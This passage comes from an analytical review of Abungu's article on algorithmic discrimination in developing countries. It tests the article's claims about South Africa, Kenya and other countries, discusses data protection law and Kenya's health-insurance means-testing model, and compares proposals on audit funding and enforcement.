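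Other entries conflict with the summary in substance. Abungu writes that every country leaves it to the injured party to go to court, but in his South African entry he says that Equality Courts also accept cases from commissions and from people acting in the public interest. A group like Foxglove could presumably bring a case there without first finding a borrower who was refused a loan. He writes in the summary that people rarely get the public records they seek, yet he reports in the Philippine entry that the Supreme Court releases non-confidential information with few impediments to those who follow the procedure. The Philippine statistics on ethnic groups also track inequalities over the years, which is the kind of baseline he says developing countries lack.

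The summary also says that private companies don't have to release information about how their tools work. They don't have to publish it routinely, but the Kenyan and South African constitutions, as the annexure notes, give people a right to information they need to protect their rights. In both countries this right extends to private bodies, so a borrower who was refused a loan could at least try to use it to get this information from the lender.

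### Checking "no evidence" against the record

Much of the survey consists of statements that there is "no evidence" of something, and Abungu doesn't say how he searched. He leaves out several bodies that were active by 2021.

South Africa is the clearest case. Its Employment Equity Act, cited in the annexure, requires larger employers to report the make-up of their workforce by race, sex and disability. Labour inspectors can order an employer to comply, and a public commission publishes the figures every year. The executive therefore enforces the Act regularly, and the figures cover more than the two characteristics in Abungu's table. However, the inspectors mainly enforce duties to plan and report, and a worker who suffers discrimination still has to complain.

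The Council for Medical Schemes, which regulates South African health insurance, came closer to what Abungu wants. In 2019 it opened an inquiry after black health practitioners complained that insurers were unfairly accusing them of fraud. The insurers used software to help pick out suspicious claims. In January 2021 the inquiry panel found, in its interim report, that black practitioners were more likely than others to be held guilty of fraud or abuse. The regulator thus compared the outcomes of a partly automated process by race, but like New York's, it acted only after people complained.

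Another law on Abungu's list created Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission and forbids public employers to take more than a third of their staff from one ethnic community. The commission published an ethnic audit of the civil service in 2011 and later audited public universities and county governments. These audits seem to contradict the statement that no Kenyan commission proactively investigates discrimination. But they cover only public jobs, so they would not provide a baseline for lending.

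The claim about non-government groups is also too strong. In India, the Internet Freedom Foundation began a project in 2020 to track the government's use of facial recognition. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and other groups went to court over a national digital identity system that they feared would exclude minorities. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the system to go ahead only with legal safeguards, though the case concerned a biometric register more than an algorithm that makes decisions. Abungu's own source on unanswered records requests in Nigeria is Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group.

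The record supports Abungu more on testing than on attention to the technology. Birhane's essay, which the Kenyan publication *The Elephant* carried in August 2020, observed that technology sold to the developing world rarely faces scrutiny. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *The Stories Algorithms Tell* (2021) warned that automated lending had outpaced most of the sector's ability to understand its risks. None of the groups named here had tested Tala or Branch as ProPublica tested COMPAS.

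### From five countries to most of the developing world

Abungu expects the same weaknesses in "a vast majority" of developing countries because they have similar problems of governance and poverty. He doesn't explain why he chose these five countries. None was a low-income country in 2021, and none is in Latin America, the Middle East or French-speaking Africa, where legal traditions and regulators differ.

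The choice could even strengthen his argument, because all five countries have human rights commissions, formal rights to information and constitutions that promise equality. If scrutiny is weak even there, it is probably weaker in poorer countries that lack these things. But this reasoning supports few conclusions about middle-income countries with stronger regulators, and South Africa already fits the general picture poorly. The survey also includes no rich country for comparison. Britain's visa tool came to light by chance and New York's inquiry began with a tweet, so regulators in some wealthy countries might not routinely look for discrimination by algorithms either.

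The five cases therefore support a narrower claim than Abungu's. Around 2021, these countries had some of the things he considers necessary, in different combinations, but there was little sign of anyone using them to test lending algorithms. It is reasonable to guess that most developing countries lack these things, but five cases are too few to confirm it.

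## The proposed reforms and how the article has been used

Abungu devotes little more than a page to reforms. Most of them would supply the conditions he found missing in the five countries, while two would change what the parties to a dispute have to prove:

- Governments should treat discrimination as a public concern and act on it, where they now leave injured people to sue.
- National statistics offices and private companies that use algorithms should regularly analyse how protected groups fare in areas such as credit scoring.
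- Governments should make open-records laws work in practice, and consider requiring companies to disclose key details of their tools, such as training data or decision rules.
- Executive agencies should police discrimination.
- Lawmakers may need to reconsider the demand that a claimant propose a less harmful alternative, at least where an algorithm helped make the decision.
- Countries should explore making companies prove that an algorithm's design takes local conditions into account.

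Regularly published statistics and a lighter burden of proof would most help the woman in the earlier lending example. She could look up the lender's approval rates for men and women, and she would no longer have to propose a better model.

Producing the statistics would cost money, since a lender that had deleted sex from its records would have to start collecting it again. Abungu leaves it to later researchers to consider whether countries with limited resources should prioritize some protected characteristics over others. The answer would affect the cost of this reform, because a lender can read a borrower's sex from an identity card but would have to ask about religion or disability, and some borrowers would reasonably refuse to answer.

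### What data protection law adds

Abungu's survey covers laws on discrimination and public records. It leaves out data protection law, which governs how organisations handle personal information, although Kenya and South Africa both had such laws by 2021. These laws are probably the closest existing thing to the disclosure he wants from private companies. Genga (2025) examined whether the two countries' data protection laws protect people with disabilities from biased algorithms, and found that both offer limited protection.

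Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A company that makes such a decision has to tell the person, who can ask it to reconsider or to decide again with human involvement, but the Act doesn't require the company to explain its reasoning. South Africa's law restricts fully automated decisions based on a profile of, among other things, someone's creditworthiness, and entitles the person to an account of the logic behind them. It doesn't require the company to say that a machine made the decision, however, so a borrower who is refused a loan may not know to ask for the reasons.

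Kenya's position is probably somewhat better than Genga suggests. Genga doesn't discuss the 2021 regulations issued under the Act, which call for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions and for processing that eliminates discriminatory effects.

Both laws are easy to avoid, however. They apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might escape them by having a clerk approve whatever the model recommends. (Genga contrasts this with European law, but the European regulation also uses the word "solely".) On Genga's reading, a Kenyan company also doesn't have to notify people if they consented or if the decision was necessary for a contract, and an app-based lender can usually claim both exceptions. No court in either country had tested these provisions when Genga wrote.

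Even a full explanation would give a claimant only part of what she needs to show indirect discrimination, because data protection rights belong to individuals and her claim depends on figures for groups. If the lender tells her that it refused her because her phone record was too short, she still does not know that the same rule excludes far more women than men.

Genga recommends that the law treat disability data as sensitive and restrict its use, because a company can't discriminate on the basis of something it doesn't know. But Genga also recommends letting companies process the same data to check their systems for bias. Proxies, which Genga also describes, weaken the case for restriction. In the American case *Mobley v Workday*, for example, a job applicant alleges that screening software could infer his race, age and disability from other information. The exception for audits looks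 more useful, and Abungu's statistics on protected groups would depend on it. Genga thinks one section of the Kenyan Act might already allow such audits, although the section doesn't mention them specifically.

Kenya's government launched a national AI strategy in March 2025, and legislators produced an AI Bill in 2026. Borrowers who are refused loans cannot enforce the strategy, and the bill is not binding until parliament passes it. Genga notes that an earlier bill, from 2023, had not become law.

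### Kenya's means test for health insurance

The best evidence on Abungu's conditions since he wrote comes from a government system in Kenya. In 2023 Kenya replaced its national health insurer with the Social Health Authority, which charges households 2.75 per cent of their income. About 83 per cent of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable record of their earnings, so the authority estimates their income with a model. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), an article by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, quotes President William Ruto's figure of 33.7 million people registered with the authority. The model does not estimate income for all of them, because salaried workers pay through deductions.

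In Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, journalists explain how they rebuilt the model and tested it. The insurer asks about 43 characteristics of a household, including its roof, its toilet and the sex of its head. The model gives each answer a weight and adds up the results:

predicted log of consumption = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each *x* is an answer, and each *b* is its weight. Consumption, meaning the value of what a household uses, stands in for income. The weights come from a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households. Towns and the countryside have separate weights.

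The journalists asked the insurer for the variables and weights in August 2025. It ignored the request until they complained to Kenya's Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November it disclosed the variables, the formula and the survey it had used, but withheld the weights. The journalists then obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau, estimated the weights from 80 per cent of the households, and compared the model's predictions with actual consumption for the other 20 per cent.

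The rebuilt model overestimated consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households and underestimated it for most of the richest. It placed 39 per cent of households in the poorest two-fifths above that group. One elderly couple in Murang'a County sometimes skipped meals, but they had a covered toilet and a radio, and the husband had spent a year at vocational school. Under the model, they would have owed more than two and a half times the correct amount.

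Such errors are hard to avoid with this method. Two households that give the same answers get the same prediction, which is close to the average for households like them, so the poorer one pays too much and the richer one too little.

The figures describe a reconstruction, and the insurer may have made undisclosed adjustments. But academics at three universities reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), and the insurer's own consultants had reached a similar conclusion. *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultancy, IDinsight, found the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households", but the government launched it anyway in 2024. When the journalists tested IDinsight's proposed changes, the share of low-income households in the correct payment band fell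 from 54 to 47 per cent. The insurer maintains that its test is fair and says it welcomes scrutiny, according to Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*.

Most of this isn't usually considered discrimination in the legal sense. Kenya's constitution doesn't name poverty among the forbidden grounds, although its list is open and a claimant could argue for adding it. A finding about women is closer to Abungu's subject. Households made up mostly of women are less often poor than others, but when they are poor, the model is more likely to fail to identify them as poor. A poor household made up mostly of women could argue that a neutral-looking formula disadvantages them because of their sex. The insurer would presumably answer that it has no better way to estimate income.

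The case strongly supports two of Abungu's reforms. Without the public survey, the journalists would have had no true figures to compare with the predictions, and without the access-to-information law they wouldn't have known which variables to use. Abungu's statement that no group outside government was watching algorithms in Kenya no longer holds, because Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, worked on the investigation with Lighthouse Reports and *The Guardian*.

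His proposal to require proof of local design looks weaker, because Kenya's insurer used a model fitted to Kenyan households and still overcharged the poor. IDinsight found that the survey was out of date, and *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* (2026) reports that people involved in Kenya's health subsidies feared the test would miss local ideas of who is poor. A stricter rule might have caught these faults. But a company could meet a simple requirement to consider local conditions by pointing to local training data, so a regulator would do better to ask for error rates on a local population.

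### Who should police discrimination

Earlier in the article, Abungu accepts either an executive agency or an independent commission as the enforcer. In his proposals he chooses executive agencies because he thinks they have the capacity and resources, while human rights commissions in developing countries rarely have enough money. He cites no source for this, and his survey gives little reason to expect agencies to take on enforcement, since he reports that none in the five countries had ever done so.

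The finding doesn't refute Abungu, because an agency can have staff and money without having used them for this purpose. But if commissions mainly lack money, a government could give them more. Abungu would need to show that teaching an agency a new job is easier than funding a body that already has that job, and he doesn't compare the two.

His preference makes most sense for private lenders, because a financial regulator can threaten a company's licence, which a human rights commission usually can't. Kenya's central bank began licensing digital lenders in 2022, and it could in principle require them to report approval rates for men and women as a condition of the licence. An existing institution would then provide both the statistics and the enforcement Abungu wants.

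Relying on executive agencies makes much less sense when the government runs the algorithm. Kenya's health insurer is itself a public agency, and its means test was part of a flagship policy of the president, so an executive agency would have had to challenge its own government's policy. The Ombudsman, formally the Commission on Administrative Justice, did force some disclosure. It is an independent commission of the kind Abungu passes over, and it had the narrow task of enforcing the right to information and a legal power to give orders. Its success was modest, since it did not obtain the weights or change anyone's premium, but it suggests that an independent body with specific powers can be useful even where the general human rights commission is weak. It seems better for licensing authorities to supervise companies and independent bodies to supervise the state than for the executive to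 supervise both.

### Whether money or institutions are missing

Galdon Clavell and Magaard offer a different explanation for the lack of scrutiny. They counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over a decade, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The count includes audits done with the operator's cooperation and those done by outsiders without it. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, so four of Abungu's five countries had none. India had three, all of commercial face or speech recognition services.

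The exact count depends on what qualifies as an audit. They exclude investigative journalism, which leaves out the test of Kenya's insurance model that appeared two months before their paper. But they include an Argentine study based on the published method of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy, which is fairly close to what the journalists did in Kenya. Adding a few cases would hardly change the overall pattern, though.

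They argue that the basic problem is funding. Auditors gain skills by doing audits, and they do audits when someone pays for them, so capacity follows demand. Every audit or assessment in their own record took place because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the 350 to 600 million dollars a year that goes specifically to AI in development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They would have funders put five conditions in their agreements:

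- An independent evaluator examines each system from design through use, and the project budget covers the cost.
- The evaluation looks at effects on people more than at the model.
- Funders include AI risks in their existing vetting and impact reviews.
- The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the findings.
- Funders pay for open tools that don't tie projects to one supplier.

The proposal has a good precedent in medicine. In 2005 the editors of medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. The editors had influence without government power because researchers wanted to publish in their journals.

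Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Eticas Foundation, whose commercial arm sells audits, published their paper, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They disclose both facts. Their argument may still be right, but their interest is a reason to look for cases where money was available and scrutiny still failed.

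Outsiders have tried to evaluate at least two government systems in developing countries. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to match records of the same person across databases, which can affect access to welfare. Amnesty International tried to audit it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty was well resourced but could not get access to the system, and in 2024 it published its method and its human rights findings instead. India has a right-to-information law, so this is close to the problem Abungu complains about, transparency that exists only on paper. In Kenya, the insurer paid consultants to evaluate the model used for means testing, and the government launched it despite their findings.

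Conditions in a funding agreement could have helped in both cases, but only if an outside funder had enough influence to insist on them. The proposal is therefore best suited to aid-funded projects. A government that pays for its own system can refuse such conditions, and so can a lending app company that raises its money from commercial investors. Most of the systems Abungu listed were lending apps.

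The two sides differ mainly on who should act first. Abungu wants the state to build institutions that can demand scrutiny, while Galdon Clavell and Magaard think that funders can create demand now and that evidence from audits will later persuade governments to regulate. Abungu is also more sceptical of commercial auditing. In a footnote on companies that hire private firms to check their algorithms, he calls the results so far "bleak". Eticas's experience partly supports his view, since the institutions that commissioned two of its three audits in Latin America, including the child-welfare audit, never released the reports. Galdon Clavell and Magaard draw a similar lesson and consider compulsory publication essential.

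Abungu is closer to Galdon Clavell and Magaard on the underlying problem than the contrast between money and institutions suggests. His introduction asks donors, among others, to fund efforts to reduce discrimination by algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint" in one section of their paper, because a warning or a risk score is useless if no institution can act on it. This seems to conflict with their claim that the gap is not at root a capacity problem, but the two statements are compatible if the first is about the state's ability to act and the second is about auditors' ability to test. On that reading, funding can produce more audits fairly quickly, but someone must still have the power to stop any discrimination the audits find.

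### How later writers have used the article

Mrashui makes substantial use of Abungu's argument in the article on hiring in Kenya, adopting his three conditions as the foundation the Kenyan legal system needs and repeating his view that remedies from rich countries are hard to copy without them. Mrashui doesn't test whether Abungu was right about Kenya, beyond a brief remark that information is often hard to obtain. Mrashui studied at Strathmore, where Abungu taught, and published in the school's law review, so the article is weak evidence of Abungu's influence elsewhere.

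Because Mrashui considers Kenyan discrimination law broad enough already, the proposals focus on helping rejected applicants use it. Employers would have to disclose the algorithms and data they use, give reasons for rejections and evaluate their systems regularly, and would face penalties if they didn't comply. New hiring tools would first have to pass tests in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial under official supervision. Kenya's capital markets regulator already runs one for financial products.

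Abungu's doubts about precautions taken before use apply to the sandbox. Mrashui has similar doubts about hiring software, so the sandbox would work only as a first filter, followed by regular checks. The duties on employers also depend on enforcement. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the example of New York City, which requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms but where fewer than 5 per cent of covered employers published one.

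Mrashui proposes a government agency with technical expertise that would help applicants prove their cases. Its model is Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which can investigate breaches and pay for individual claims. Mrashui cites Abungu in support of an active executive, but the British body is an independent commission, the type of institution that Abungu thought less suitable. The power to fund claims would also meet Abungu's objection that refused applicants can't afford experts, which his own reforms don't directly address.

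Neither Genga nor Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite Abungu, although they cover much of the same ground.
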